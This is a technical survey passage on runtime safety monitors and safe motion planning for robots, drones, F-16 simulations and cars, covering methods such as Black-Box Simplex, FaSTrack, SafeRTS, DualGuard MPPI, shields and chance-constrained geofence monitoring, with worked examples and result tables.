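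The monitor checks that each proposed sequence keeps the robots at least 1.7 units apart throughout and ends with them heading along straight lines that do not cross. Sheikhi and colleagues conclude that robots that pass the second check can never collide later, because the last command is zero acceleration.

This test can miss unsafe paths. If two robots drive towards each other on parallel lines one unit apart, they pass the test because their lines never cross, even though they will come within one unit of each other. The monitor could instead calculate how close the robots would get on their straight paths. The flaw may not have mattered in these simulations, since the fallback sends the robots outwards. But the safety theorem requires a correct monitor, so such an error would invalidate the guarantee.

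In a run with seven robots, the fallback controller proposed an unsafe sequence at the eleventh step. The monitor rejected it, and the robots followed the stored sequence to safety. In a run with twelve robots, the monitor rejected ten proposals, and all the robots still reached their targets without coming closer than 1.724 units. When sensor readings or movements were slightly uncertain, the check took about two milliseconds on a laptop for seven robots, which have 28 state variables in total.

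In larger groups, the basic design is safe but unproductive. One conflict between two robots makes the whole group fall back on the stored sequence, and the robots can alternate between advancing and retreating without making progress. Sheikhi and colleagues therefore let the monitor combine the new and stored sequences. It replaces one conflicting robot's part of the new sequence with that robot's part of the stored one, then checks the result. It repeats this with other robots until the combination passes. In the worst case, every robot ends up with its stored commands, which are already known to be safe.

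The table gives the average share of robots that reached or came close to their targets within 200 steps, over 20 runs.

| Robots | Whole group falls back | Robots fall back one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 14 | 0% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 80% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

The low figure for twelve robots in the basic design shows that the successful twelve-robot run was not typical.

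The second study simulated groups of F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle at 807 feet per second. The planner flew each aircraft straight across, so they would have collided in the middle. The fallback used neural networks that approximate a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were designed for two aircraft, so each aircraft ran them against every other one and followed the advice about the closest. The first stored sequence had every aircraft fly in clockwise circles forever.

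The monitor simulated each proposed sequence and required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. At the end of the simulation, the aircraft had to be flying almost level, and every pair had to have been moving apart for several seconds. Two aircraft that are moving apart will continue to do so if they fly straight at constant speed, so this test is sound for the model.

With three aircraft, the neural networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both systems were safe. The smallest distance was 5,342 feet with the networks and 1,600 feet with Black-Box Simplex, so Black-Box Simplex changed the planner's routes much less. With fifteen aircraft and 240 state variables, the networks alone were again unsafe. Under Black-Box Simplex, the aircraft flew a roundabout-like pattern that nobody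 had programmed and stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

That half-foot margin shows how much freedom an exact check can give the planner. But a real F-16 at that speed covers half a foot in less than a thousandth of a second, so wind or a small error in the model would use up the margin at once.

Computing time would also be a problem. On the researchers' laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If one processor simulates fifteen aircraft in turn, it can cover only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, but an aircraft takes nearly two minutes to cross the circle. With a processor for each aircraft, the simulation could cover about 110 seconds.

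### Allowing for the difference between plan and motion

A robot never follows its plan exactly, because the planner's model is simplified and wind or uneven ground adds error. The monitor therefore has to check every path the robot might take while trying to follow the plan.

FaSTrack, short for Fast and Safe Tracking, does this with a single bound on the distance between the robot and its plan. Engineers compute the bound in advance by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, as a game between the simple planning model and a more realistic model of the robot. The planning model tries to get away, and the robot tries to stay close. If r is the starting state of the robot relative to the plan, the game has the value

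V(r) = min_u max_{p,w} max_{τ ≥ 0} e(τ),

where u is the robot's control, p the planning model's choice of motion, w the disturbance and e(τ) the distance between robot and plan at time τ. The smallest value of V is the tracking error bound B. If the robot starts in a state where V equals B, the controller that achieves this value keeps it within B of the plan, whatever the planner does.

For example, suppose that the plan is a point that moves along a line at up to 1 m/s and can reverse instantly, while the robot can change its speed by at most 5 m/s². When the point reverses from full speed, the robot needs 0.4 seconds to match it, and their relative position changes by 0.4 metres. A good controller keeps the robot 0.2 metres behind the point before the reversal, so that afterwards the robot is 0.2 metres off on the other side. The bound is therefore 0.2 metres.

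At run time, the system widens every obstacle by B, and the planner searches the remaining space with the simple model. Any planner can be used, including a random tree search, and calculating B doesn't require a map. But B can be large. In this example it grows with the square of the planned speed, so it would be 20 metres at 10 m/s.

Kousik and colleagues criticize this approach as too cautious, because the bound has to cover every motion the planning model could make, even those a sensible planner would never choose. They add that the numerical solution isn't guaranteed to overestimate the error. Their alternative, reachability-based trajectory design (RTD), limits the planner to a family of trajectories described by a few parameters, which for their Segway are a speed and a rate of turn.

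Before deployment, engineers bound the tracking error for a parameterized family of trajectories and compute a reachable set. For each choice of parameters, this set contains every position that any part of the robot could occupy. At run time, the planner uses the set to rule out all parameters that could lead to a collision with a detected obstacle, and picks the best of those that remain. Every trajectory is long enough for the robot to stop, so if the planner doesn't find a new one in time, the robot continues along its old trajectory and brakes.

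This works only if the sensors have enough range. Suppose the car drives at 10 m/s and replans every half second. It covers 5 metres while computing a new plan and another 5 before the following plan is due, and it may then need 10 metres to stop. Its sensors therefore need a range of at least 20 metres, or the car must treat the space beyond their range as an obstacle.

Kousik and colleagues compared RTD with an RRT planner and with nonlinear model predictive control, which optimizes a sequence of commands. They ran each planner in 1,000 random simulated environments per robot and allowed it half a second to compute each plan.

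| Planner | Segway reached goal | Segway crashed | Rover reached goal | Rover crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTD | 96.3% | 0% | 95.4% | 0% |
| RRT | 78.2% | 2.4% | 97.6% | 0.1% |
| Model predictive control | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Model predictive control was too slow to get the robots moving properly, so it never crashed. The RRT planner tried to include a braking maneuver in every plan, but nothing guaranteed that the maneuver was safe. In one run, it didn't find a new plan in a gap between obstacles, so it tried to brake along the old one. The Segway couldn't follow that path exactly and touched an obstacle.

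RRT did slightly better than RTD at reaching the goal on the Rover, a small car on a simple road, because the researchers could tune RRT's heuristics to that road. When they increased the padding around obstacles to 0.65 metres for the Segway, RRT had no crashes but reached the goal in only 71.9% of runs, even with ten seconds for each plan. These results show the risk of running RRT without a verified way to stop, but not how well it would do with a monitor that stores a verified stopping manoeuvre.

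### Certified plans for generative planners

Generative planners are neural networks that learn to produce trajectories from examples, or that turn an image and a written instruction into a route. They are usually far too large for formal verification. Nath and colleagues certify individual plans instead of the planner. A small neural controller tracks each plan, and their verification software computes the reachable set from a box of starting states. If this set avoids the obstacles and ends inside the goal region, the plan goes into a library.

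At run time, the generative planner still proposes a trajectory, but the robot follows the most similar plan in the library. In one test with a simulated planar drone, 78.5% of 126 plans from a diffusion model were safe when the drone executed them directly, compared with 94.4% with the tracking controller. In another test, a vision-language model planned routes for a wheeled robot, and only 16% of 50 runs were safe even with the tracking controller. In both tests, Nath and colleagues certified library plans for every starting state in the chosen box.

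The library has to be large enough to contain something close to what the planner wants. If each random draw has probability p of being close enough, then after C draws the chance that the library contains a suitable plan is at least

1 − e^(−pC).

The proof assumes that the vehicle's motion is deterministic and that plans close to a safe one can also be certified. If each draw has a probability p = 5% of producing a plan that can be certified, 60 draws give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Certifying a plan for the planar drone took about two minutes, so certifying 60 plans one after another would take about two hours. For the drone with twelve state variables, each plan took 36 minutes, so 60 would take about 36 hours.

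The system can reuse the stored sets if obstacles move. In a test with many starting states, comparing them with a new arrangement of obstacles took about 0.12 seconds. But the certificate covers the robot only until it reaches the goal region. Permanent safety also requires showing that the robot can stay there or has another certified plan to follow.

### Checking the mission as well as the motion

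A plan can avoid every collision and still fail, for example by skipping a required stop or using up the fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) adds these requirements to the monitor. The monitor predicts several steps ahead and accepts a command only if the car stays safe and can still pass its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach the goal within its fuel budget. Otherwise, a fallback controller keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

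The monitor was tested in a highway simulator by inserting faults into the planner's commands, with random traffic and timing. Over 108 runs per method, the mission success rate was 44% without a monitor and 73% with this one. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety also scored 44% and detected none of the mission faults. It wasn't designed to look for them, but the result shows that collision checks alone don't protect a mission.

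The monitor's success rate rose from 52% with one step of prediction to 72% with four, and hardly improved with more. In runs without faults, the monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of feasible commands, depending on the number of steps. These rejection rates follow no clear pattern and seem to come from very few runs.

Tsai and Hariri also analysed 30 unsuccessful runs. The fallback took over in all of them, but the missions still failed, and 24 involved a driving safety failure. Their monitor checks a limited number of future steps and doesn't require a stored maneuver that is safe forever, so it can't guarantee that the fallback will succeed. Such a maneuver is also harder to find for a mission, because parking may keep a car safe forever but won't get it to its destination.

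### Fail-safe plans on the road

On a public road, the check also has to allow for what other drivers might do. If the monitor always checked plans against the worst that every driver might do, the car could hardly move in dense traffic, so fail-safe planning uses two trajectories. The intended trajectory is based on what other drivers will most likely do. An emergency trajectory branches off from it and must stay safe for every movement other drivers could make within assumed limits. Sheikhi and colleagues describe earlier work of this kind as similar to their own design.

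Suppose a car follows another at 20 m/s. The driver ahead will probably keep going, but could brake at up to 8 m/s² and stop in 25 metres. The following car reacts after half a second and brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 50 metres to stop. The emergency trajectory is therefore safe only if the gap is at least 25 metres, although a much smaller gap would be enough if the driver ahead kept going. The monitor rejects any plan that would bring the car closer than 25 metres at this speed.

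The car needs to execute the emergency trajectory only if it runs out of checked plans. The monitor can look for the latest point at which the car could still leave the intended trajectory safely, for example by binary search. A later point gives the planner more time to find a new plan, so the car makes fewer unnecessary emergency maneuvers.

Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, in *Safe Temporal Planning for Urban Driving*, observe that planners often treat the search for a safe stop as an afterthought. Where the car stops also matters, because a car standing in a motorway lane can be hit from behind. Sheikhi and colleagues suggest steering to the side of the road before stopping, which requires a longer maneuver and a free space at the roadside.

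In January 2026 Nvidia said that its driving software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car, runs a learned planner alongside a second stack of conventional software that provides safety guardrails. This is Nvidia's own claim, and it doesn't establish that the second stack has a verified safe region or keeps a permanently safe plan in reserve. The system also requires the driver to supervise it, so the driver is still the last fallback.

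## Can safety be built into the random or heuristic search itself?

When a monitor checks only finished plans, the planner wastes the time it spent on any plan the monitor rejects. The planner can avoid some of this waste by testing for safety during the search and discarding unsafe branches as soon as they appear.

For the braking car, the margin h can serve as this test. Suppose a tree search reaches a state in which the car is 8 metres from the wall at 10 m/s. In each step of 0.1 seconds, the car can brake fully, hold its speed or accelerate at 3 m/s². After seven steps, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 branches below this state. None of them has hit the wall yet, so a collision check accepts them all. But every one will crash, because h was already −2 when the search reached the state. A search that tests h discards the state immediately and explores other states instead.

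### Random trees with a limit on risk

Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017), in *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty*, apply this idea to robots that don't know exactly where the obstacles are. Their planner is an RRT that adds a branch only if the probability of a collision anywhere on the path from the root stays below a chosen limit.

One algorithm bounds the probability that a path hits an obstacle by using regions called shadows. An ε-shadow contains the whole obstacle with probability at least 1 − ε, so a path that stays outside it hits that obstacle with probability at most ε. The sum of these ε values over all obstacles is an upper bound on the path's collision risk. If every obstacle had the same ε, a distant obstacle would add as much to the sum as a close one. The algorithm therefore enlarges each shadow separately until it almost touches the path. A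 larger shadow has a smaller ε, so a distant obstacle adds almost nothing.

Finding the right size takes few collision checks, because each check halves the remaining range. In one example, six checks per obstacle were enough to certify a path with a collision risk of about 2 in 100,000. Showing the same risk by simulation with 95% confidence would take about 136,000 runs without a collision.

The planner's main test put a point robot in a box with two exits, one of them too narrow to pass safely. With collision risk limited to 0.5%, the tree grew out through the wider exit, and the planner used the shadows to certify that the final path's risk was below 0.26%. This figure assumes that errors in the estimated position of each obstacle face follow a normal distribution. It also covers only the path itself, so a vehicle with momentum would still need a safe maneuver at the end.

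The limit on risk probably removes the planner's probabilistic completeness. In an ordinary RRT, the same continuations are available from a state however the tree reached it. With a risk limit, they also depend on the risk already accumulated. Suppose the tree reaches a doorway by a path with a risk of 0.4%, and the only way onward passes another obstacle and adds 0.2%. If the total of 0.6% exceeds the limit, the planner has to reject that continuation, although a path that reached the doorway with a risk of 0.1% could have used it. Axelrod and colleagues say they do not believe their method is probabilistically complete.

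### Branches that bend around obstacles

CBF-RRT*, a variant of RRT* by Ahmad, Belta and Tron (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling-based Motion Planning with Control Barrier Functions*, uses a safety filter to grow the tree, so it doesn't have to reject branches afterwards. For each random sample, it takes four steps:

1. It finds the nearest state in the tree.
2. It computes the commands that would steer the robot from there towards the sample if there were no obstacles.
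3. It simulates these commands, and at every time step replaces the command with the closest one that satisfies the barrier condition.
4. It adds the state where the simulation ends to the tree.

If an obstacle is in the way, the branch bends around it or stops short, and ends somewhere other than planned. The planner keeps this branch anyway, so it discards no samples, and it never runs a separate collision check.

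RRT* also shortens its paths by reconnecting existing states, which requires a branch to end exactly at a given state. For this step, CBF-RRT* uses a second controller with an added constraint that steers the robot towards the target state. The solver may relax this constraint but not the barrier condition. If the robot gets stuck on the way, the planner drops the connection.

The proof that CBF-RRT* is probabilistically complete resembles the one for RRT, with a chain of balls along a path that keeps some distance from the obstacles. It makes three further assumptions:

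- Without obstacles, the user can always compute commands that steer the robot from one state to any other reachable state.
- The filter moves the end of a branch by less than half the path's distance from the obstacles.
- The controller for reconnecting states reaches its target exactly.

The second assumption is hard to check. If the path stays 20 centimetres away from all obstacles, for example, the filter must shift the end of a branch by less than 10 centimetres. Ahmad and colleagues state that a designer can meet this limit by tuning the barrier function, but the designer usually doesn't know the clearance in advance. They also leave open whether the paths approach the lowest possible cost, as RRT* paths do.

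The only tests of the method were simulations of a wheeled robot among obstacles, with 20 runs per algorithm. An adaptive version, which concentrates its samples around the best paths so far, found a path with fewer tree states than the other algorithms, which needed more than 200. But the adaptive version also tries to connect every new state directly to the goal, which probably explains much of its lead. The comparison counts tree states rather than computing time, so it doesn't show whether solving a quadratic program at every step is faster than checking for collisions.

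Mission rules can guide the tree in a similar way. *RRT^η* (Ahmad, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores unfinished branches against rules such as visiting one region before another. The score is an interval that contains every value the finished plan could still achieve. If the upper end is negative, no continuation can satisfy the rule, so a planner can drop the branch.

### Planning for broken thrusters

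A plan may be safe only as long as the hardware works. In *Resilient Motion Planning for Free-Flying Space Robots under Actuator Failures*, de Maddalena, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) built an RRT* planner for a floating robot with eight thrusters. Their model has four modes: all thrusters work, the sideways ones have failed, the lengthwise ones have failed, or all have failed. For each mode, they compute in advance the set of states from which the robot can still reach a given waypoint.

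The planner then tracks the probability of being in each mode along every branch. If p_k is the list of these four probabilities at waypoint k, the next list is

p_(k+1) = R P p_k.

The matrix P contains the probabilities that thrusters fail during one step, and R sets the probability to zero for every mode in which the robot can't reach the next waypoint. The mode probabilities left at the goal add up to the probability that the robot gets there. The planner looks for the path with the highest such total, with a small penalty for distance, instead of discarding branches above a risk limit.

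In the published example, the robot has to fly around an obstacle, with a 1% chance of a failure in each step. An intermediate plan had a success probability of 0.878, and the final plan, after 2,000 samples, reached 0.951. The final plan's success probability drops only during the first four steps, while the robot moves out from behind the obstacle. After that, the robot flies straight at the goal and would drift there even without thrusters. The probability that nothing fails during the flight is 0.904, so 4.7 percentage points of the final plan's success probability come from flights in which the robot reaches the goal despite failures.

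The plan still fails in 4.9% of cases, so this planner measures and reduces risk but doesn't provide a safety envelope. Someone also has to estimate the probabilities it uses. de Maddalena and colleagues ran two scenarios on a real robot floating over a flat floor, and it reached the goal even after they disabled all its thrusters. They ran each case once and caused the failure only after the robot had cleared the obstacle. The runs show that the robot can execute such a plan but don't test the figure of 0.951.

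### Heuristic search under a deadline

Real-time heuristic search must choose an action within a fixed time, long before it has found a complete path to the goal. It examines a limited number of states, moves towards the most promising one and starts again. Cserna (2019), in *Real-Time Planning for Robots*, examines how this leads vehicles into dead ends, states from which they can no longer reach the goal. For example, a car moving too fast to stop before an obstacle is in a dead end. The heuristic can make dead ends more likely, because the states it rates closest to the goal are often those in which the car is moving fastest.

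Cserna's algorithm, SafeRTS, needs the user to supply a test that recognizes some safe states, such as a car at a standstill, and an estimate of how many steps separate a given state from the nearest safe one. For the car, this estimate can be the number of steps it needs to stop.

SafeRTS alternates between making progress and proving safety:

1. It examines ten states in the usual way, looking for a route to the goal.
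2. It takes the most promising state at the edge of the search and examines up to ten states in search of a way from there to a safe state.
3. If it finds one, it marks the states along the way as having an escape, and returns to step 1.
4. If it doesn't, it doubles both budgets before it returns to step 1, because the next proof may need more effort.

When time runs out, the vehicle moves towards the most promising state, but only as far as the last state with a proven escape. If there is no such state, it waits where it is, provided it can, and keeps searching. With a limit of 1,000 states per decision, SafeRTS could make five complete attempts at a proof even if all of them failed. If it tried to prove every state safe, it could use the whole limit on a few of them.

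#### Traffic and racetrack tests

Cserna compared SafeRTS with a standard real-time algorithm (LSS-LRTA*) and two simpler safe versions of it. In the traffic problem, tested on 100 random grids, an agent crosses a 50-by-50 grid full of moving obstacles, with scattered bunkers where nothing can hit it. In the racetrack problem, tested on three tracks with 25 starting positions each, a vehicle can change its speed in each direction by only one unit per step.

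The standard algorithm crashed in a significant share of runs, even when it could examine 1,000 states per decision. One of the simpler versions only recorded safe states that the normal search happened to find. It crashed less often but was still unreliable. The other simpler version first searched every sequence of up to ten steps for a safe state. It was much safer than the standard algorithm but drove slowly because it spent so much time on unpromising sequences. SafeRTS never failed and had a higher average speed than the two simpler versions.

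Cserna also proves that SafeRTS keeps the vehicle safe and eventually reaches the goal. The main conditions are that the number of states is finite, the start is safe, the vehicle can wait in every safe state, and the goal is reachable from every safe state. A car can meet the waiting condition by parking, but an aircraft would need something like a holding pattern. The proof covers a version that commits only to actions ending in a safe state. The experiments used a version that may stop at a state with a proven escape, because it performed slightly better, and the traffic runs didn't always start in a safe state. The proof therefore doesn't cover the perfect record in the traffic runs, which is supported only by testing.

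No real-time algorithm can guarantee both safety and success in every problem. Cserna's argument places a planner at a fork in the road, where it can examine k states before it has to act. If the next k + 1 states look the same on both branches, the planner cannot determine which branch leads to the goal and which to a dead end. Safe real-time search therefore works only where safe states are common enough to find in time.

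#### Planning a stop on a city street

The thesis also adapts the method to urban driving. The planner first looks for a fast trajectory without checking whether the car can stop. It then tries to find a safe stop from the end of this trajectory and, if that fails, from earlier and earlier points. On a simulated 100-metre stretch of road, Cserna compared it with a planner that searches for a complete trajectory ending in a stop. The new planner examined about a thousandth as many states and produced faster trajectories.

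Part of the gain in speed comes from allowing the new planner to assume harder braking in its emergency stops, since the car would rarely have to carry them out. In one test setting, comfortable braking was 1 m/s² and emergency braking 1.8 m/s². From the speed limit of 15 m/s, the car needs 112.5 metres to stop comfortably, which is more than the length of the road, but only 62.5 metres in an emergency. The other planner would probably also have driven faster if it had been allowed to brake this hard.

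### Screening the samples in MPPI

MPPI averages whole sequences of commands, so it has no branches to cut off. *DualGuard MPPI* (Borquez, Raus and colleagues, 2025) instead corrects the sequences while simulating them. It first computes a Hamilton-Jacobi value function, which is positive wherever the vehicle can still avoid every obstacle. It checks this function at every simulated step and, when the value reaches zero, replaces the random command with the one that best keeps the vehicle safe. Every sampled trajectory then stays clear of the obstacles, and MPPI combines them with its usual weighted average.

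This average can still be unsafe, as with the car that steers straight at a pole. DualGuard therefore applies the same filter again to the final command before the vehicle executes it.

The table shows how many of 100 simulated runs reached the goal in time and how many ended in a collision. The car moved at a constant 2 m/s among 40 round obstacles, and the quadrotor flew among ten spheres. Shield-MPPI penalizes samples that violate a barrier condition, then applies an approximate correction to the final command.

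| Method | Car, 1,000 samples: goal / collision | Car, 60 samples: goal / collision | Quadrotor, 500 samples: goal / collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only | 49 / 50 | 11 / 89 | 14 / 86 |
| Collision penalty and final filter | 80 / 0 | 70 / 0 | 68 / 0 |
| Shield-MPPI | 83 / 0 | 64 / 0 | 69 / 21 |
| DualGuard | 99 / 0 | 96 / 0 | 75 / 0 |

Filtering the final command was enough to prevent collisions, and also filtering the samples helped the vehicle reach its goal. Filtering the samples helped most when there were few of them. When most random sequences run into obstacles, ordinary MPPI has few left to average, whereas DualGuard can use all 60 sequences. The gain was much smaller for the quadrotor, which still ran out of time in a quarter of its runs.

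Borquez and colleagues also raced a miniature car around a track, using 1,000 samples per decision. The versions that relied on penalties alone left the track at a tight corner. DualGuard averaged 1.10 m/s, compared with 1.03 to 1.04 m/s for the other safe methods. Filtering the samples raised the computing time from about 1.8 to 2.5 milliseconds, well within the 20 available.

The main computational burden comes before the vehicle moves. Computing the value function requires a known map and a grid over all state variables (three for the cars and six for the quadrotor). If the obstacles change, the function has to be recomputed, and Borquez and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method in rapidly changing surroundings.

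### Shields for tree search and reinforcement learning

When a system chooses from a short list of actions, a component called a shield can remove the unsafe ones before the choice. Engineers build the shield from a discrete model, which lists a finite number of states and all the states that each action could lead to. They start with every state that isn't a failure, then repeatedly delete any state in which every action could lead to a failure or a deleted state, until there are no more to delete. The remaining states are the largest control invariant set of the model. In each, the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to a state in the set.

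Suppose a car drives on a road divided into cells. In each step it lowers its speed by one, keeps it or raises it by one, then moves forward as many cells as its new speed. From speed v, full braking takes (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 cells, so the set contains the states with at least that many free cells ahead.

If the car is at speed 3 with four free cells ahead, braking slows it to speed 2 and leaves two free cells, and it needs only one to stop. Keeping its speed would leave one free cell when it needs three. The shield therefore allows only braking. With six free cells, it also allows the car to keep its speed, but not to accelerate.

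Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses an action by simulating many possible futures, can apply the shield at every step of every simulation, so that no simulation passes through a state from which a crash is unavoidable in the model. In reinforcement learning, the shield can remove unsafe actions before the policy randomly selects one. If the policy assigns probabilities of 70% to accelerating, 20% to keeping the speed and 10% to braking, and the shield forbids accelerating, the probabilities of the other two rise to 67% and 33%.

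The policy then learns only from actions that the system executed, which avoids the action aliasing that filters can cause. But the policy never learns that the forbidden actions are dangerous, so removing the shield after training could be as harmful as removing a filter.

A shield's guarantee covers the discrete model, so it applies to the real car only if the model lists every cell the car could reach from any position in its current cell, which might be ten metres long. The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does on a Hamilton-Jacobi grid. Shields therefore suit decisions such as when to change lanes better than the control of individual motors.

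### Constraints inside the search compared with an outer check

In the DualGuard simulations, the constraints inside the search made the vehicle more useful, and the final check was enough to keep it safe.

If nothing checks the finished plan, the safety argument has to cover the planner's own code. CBF-RRT* runs no separate collision check, so an error in its barrier function or solver could put an unsafe branch into the tree, and no later step would catch it. SafeRTS stores its proofs for reuse, and if an obstacle has moved since, a state marked as having an escape may no longer have one. Cserna's driving planner discards its search graph after every cycle because the surroundings may have changed. If a programmer forgot this step, the planner would usually work but occasionally rely on an outdated proof. Engineers would also have to repeat the verification whenever they changed the search,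 which an outer monitor is meant to avoid.

An outer monitor adds little computing time if the planner outputs the evidence for its plan's safety. Axelrod and colleagues point out that a second system can easily verify their shadows, since it only has to confirm each shadow's probability and check that the path stays outside them. SafeRTS could pass on the escape route it found, and the monitor could simulate that one route instead of repeating the search. Desai and colleagues wanted this kind of protection when they put a monitor behind a deliberately faulty RRT*.

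The outer monitor helps most if it doesn't share the planner's errors. DualGuard's final filter protects against unsafe averages, but it uses the same value function as the first filter, so neither will avoid an obstacle that is missing from the map.

The test inside the search also has to be at least as strict as the monitor's. Suppose the planner's test assumes the car can brake at 5 m/s², while the monitor's assumes only 4 m/s². At 10 m/s, the planner accepts a gap of 10 metres but the monitor requires 12.5, so the monitor will keep rejecting plans that passed the planner's test. If both tests use 4 m/s², rejections should be rare, and each one gives engineers a reason to look for a fault in the planner.

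## What does the guarantee mean when disturbances or the safety check are random?

A safety claim can involve randomness in the planner's samples, in physical disturbances such as gusts and patches of ice, and in the monitor itself. Some monitors test a plan by simulating it under randomly drawn disturbances, so the same plan could pass one test and fail the next. A figure such as "99.9% safe" is only useful if the designer states which sources of randomness it covers.

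### What a worst-case check removes

Suppose the monitor accepts a plan only if the vehicle stays safe under every disturbance in a set W. If the model is correct, an accepted plan can fail only when the actual disturbance lies outside W, so

P(violation) ≤ P(disturbance outside W).

The planner's samples don't appear on the right-hand side, because the check holds for each accepted plan separately. They still affect how often the monitor rejects a plan, and therefore how much the vehicle gets done. Nath and colleagues' certified plans have this kind of guarantee, even if the planner is stochastic.

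However carefully the monitor checks the plan, a disturbance may still exceed the limit the check assumes. At 10 m/s, the braking car needs 12.5 metres to stop if a slope or a wet road can reduce its braking by up to 1 m/s². If the loss exceeds 1 m/s² in one stop out of 10,000, the car may hit the wall in up to that fraction of stops.

A monitor that relies on its own random samples adds another term to the right-hand side, the probability that it accepts an unsafe plan. The guarantee then depends on the planner again, because a planner that proposes many borderline plans gives the monitor more chances to err.

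### Chance constraints

Some disturbances have no natural upper limit. If engineers model wind with a normal distribution, any gust is possible, and a set W that contained every gust would rule out every plan. A chance constraint instead requires that

P(the vehicle stays in the safe region) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the risk the designer accepts. Suppose the car's stopping distance from 10 m/s follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10 metres and a standard deviation of half a metre. With α = 1%, the car needs a gap of about 11.2 metres.

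Most chance constraints are much harder to evaluate. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) call the general problem intractable. Designers rarely know the distribution of the disturbances, and even if they did, they would have to add up the probabilities of all possible trajectories.

#### A geofence monitor for drones

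The calculation becomes easy if the model is linear and the disturbances are normal. Yoon, Chou and colleagues, in *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Linear Stochastic Systems*, use this to warn when a drone is about to leave a permitted area. Their model advances in steps of δ = 0.4 seconds:

x(t + δ) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + Cw(t).

Here x is the state, u is the commanded acceleration, w is a normally distributed disturbance, and A, B and C are fixed matrices. Six of the 30 state variables are the drone's position and velocity in three dimensions. The other 24 store the last four prediction errors for each of those six, because a gust that pushes the drone off course at one step will probably still be pushing it at the next.

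As in SOTER, the monitor doesn't need to know how the controller works. It checks whether any sequence of commands would leave the drone inside the fence after N steps with probability at least θ. For a straight fence, this takes three steps:

1. Before the flight, the software finds a distance M such that the disturbances shift the drone towards or away from the fence by at most M, with probability θ.
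2. During the flight, the monitor takes the drone's current command as given and sets every later command to the limit that pushes the drone hardest back inside.
3. It raises an alarm if this would leave the drone less than M inside the fence.

Suppose a drone is flying at a fence at a steady 10 m/s and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in any direction. It covers 4 metres before the next command, then needs another 25 metres to brake to a stop. If the disturbances have a standard deviation of 1.5 metres over that time and θ is 99%, M is about 3.9 metres. The monitor therefore raises an alarm if the fence is less than about 33 metres away.

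This calculation only covers the drone's position at the end of the N steps. If the drone in the example keeps accelerating away from the fence after it stops, it returns after 10.4 seconds to a point 4 metres beyond where it started. Ignoring the allowance for wind, a monitor that checked only that moment would accept a fence 10 metres away, although the drone would first overshoot it by 19 metres. Yoon and colleagues therefore run a separate monitor for every number of steps. But each monitor may rely on a different sequence of commands, so passing them all doesn't prove that one sequence keeps the drone inside the fence throughout.

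The method was tested on recordings from a 2017 flight over grassland. The model was fitted to 800 seconds of data, and the later data was used to test 250 randomly placed fences, with 30 monitors that predicted between 0.4 and 12 seconds ahead. The monitors missed fewer than 1% of the fence crossings, and fewer than 0.3% of their results were false alarms.

Some misses are inherent in the method, because the drone's controller may not use an available way to avoid the crossing. This would matter less in a Simplex system, whose fallback could carry out the escape. All 250 fences were tested on one flight in light wind of about 3 m/s, so they are far from 250 independent tests. The monitors never took control, and the miss rate is a share of crossings, so it doesn't measure how often a protected drone would leave its area.

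With a small change, the monitor can report the highest θ for which an escape exists instead of a yes or no. Designers can then set several warning levels, as in *Online Monitoring and Risk Assessment of Non-Cooperative UAVs* (2026), where an advisory warning comes while the drone is still well clear of the no-fly zone.

The definition of the probability matters as much as the threshold. The drone monitor in *The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (2020) intervenes when the chance of entering a no-fly zone exceeds 5%, but it defines that chance as the highest probability for any single location in the zone. If ten locations each had a 4% chance, the total chance of entering the zone could be as high as 40% without triggering an intervention.

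### From one step to a whole mission

A risk of 1 in 10,000 per step may sound small, but at ten checks a second, an hour contains 36,000 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of an hour without a violation is

(1 − 0.0001)^36,000 ≈ 2.7%,

so the chance of at least one violation is about 97%. To keep the risk for the hour below 1 in 1,000, the risk per step has to be about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸.

In the stopping example, a gap of about 12.7 metres would meet this limit, only a metre and a half more than the 1% limit requires. But this figure is valid only if the normal distribution holds more than five standard deviations from the mean. A thousand test stops could roughly confirm the 1% figure but would provide almost no evidence about events this rare. Without assuming a distribution, the 3/N rule requires roughly 10⁸ failure-free samples at 95% confidence. Dividing the hour into steps saves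 no testing, because collecting that many samples at ten a second takes 3,000 hours, as long as it would take to show directly that the risk per hour is below 1 in 1,000.

Real steps are rarely independent, since a gust that affects one step usually affects the next. Suppose violations come in bursts of 100 consecutive steps, and the average rate is still 1 in 10,000 steps. An hour has 0.036 bursts on average, and only about 3.5% of hours contain a violation. A designer who doesn't know how violations cluster can add up the risks of all the steps, because the chance of at least one violation can't exceed this sum. Axelrod and colleagues prove that the sum is close to the true risk when failures are rare and independent.

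Replanning can raise the total risk even if every plan stays within the limit. Axelrod and colleagues describe a robot that may follow any path with a collision risk below 0.3. It first chooses a path with a risk just below 0.3, almost all of which comes from the first obstacle. After passing that obstacle, it switches to a riskier path for the rest of the route, again with a risk just below 0.3. Its total risk is then about 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51.

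They prevent this by adding the risk the robot has already taken to the risk of its remaining plan and requiring the sum to stay within the limit. If a vehicle's risk limit is 1 in 1,000 for an hour and it uses six-tenths of that in the first ten minutes, the risk of its remaining plan must stay within the other four-tenths.

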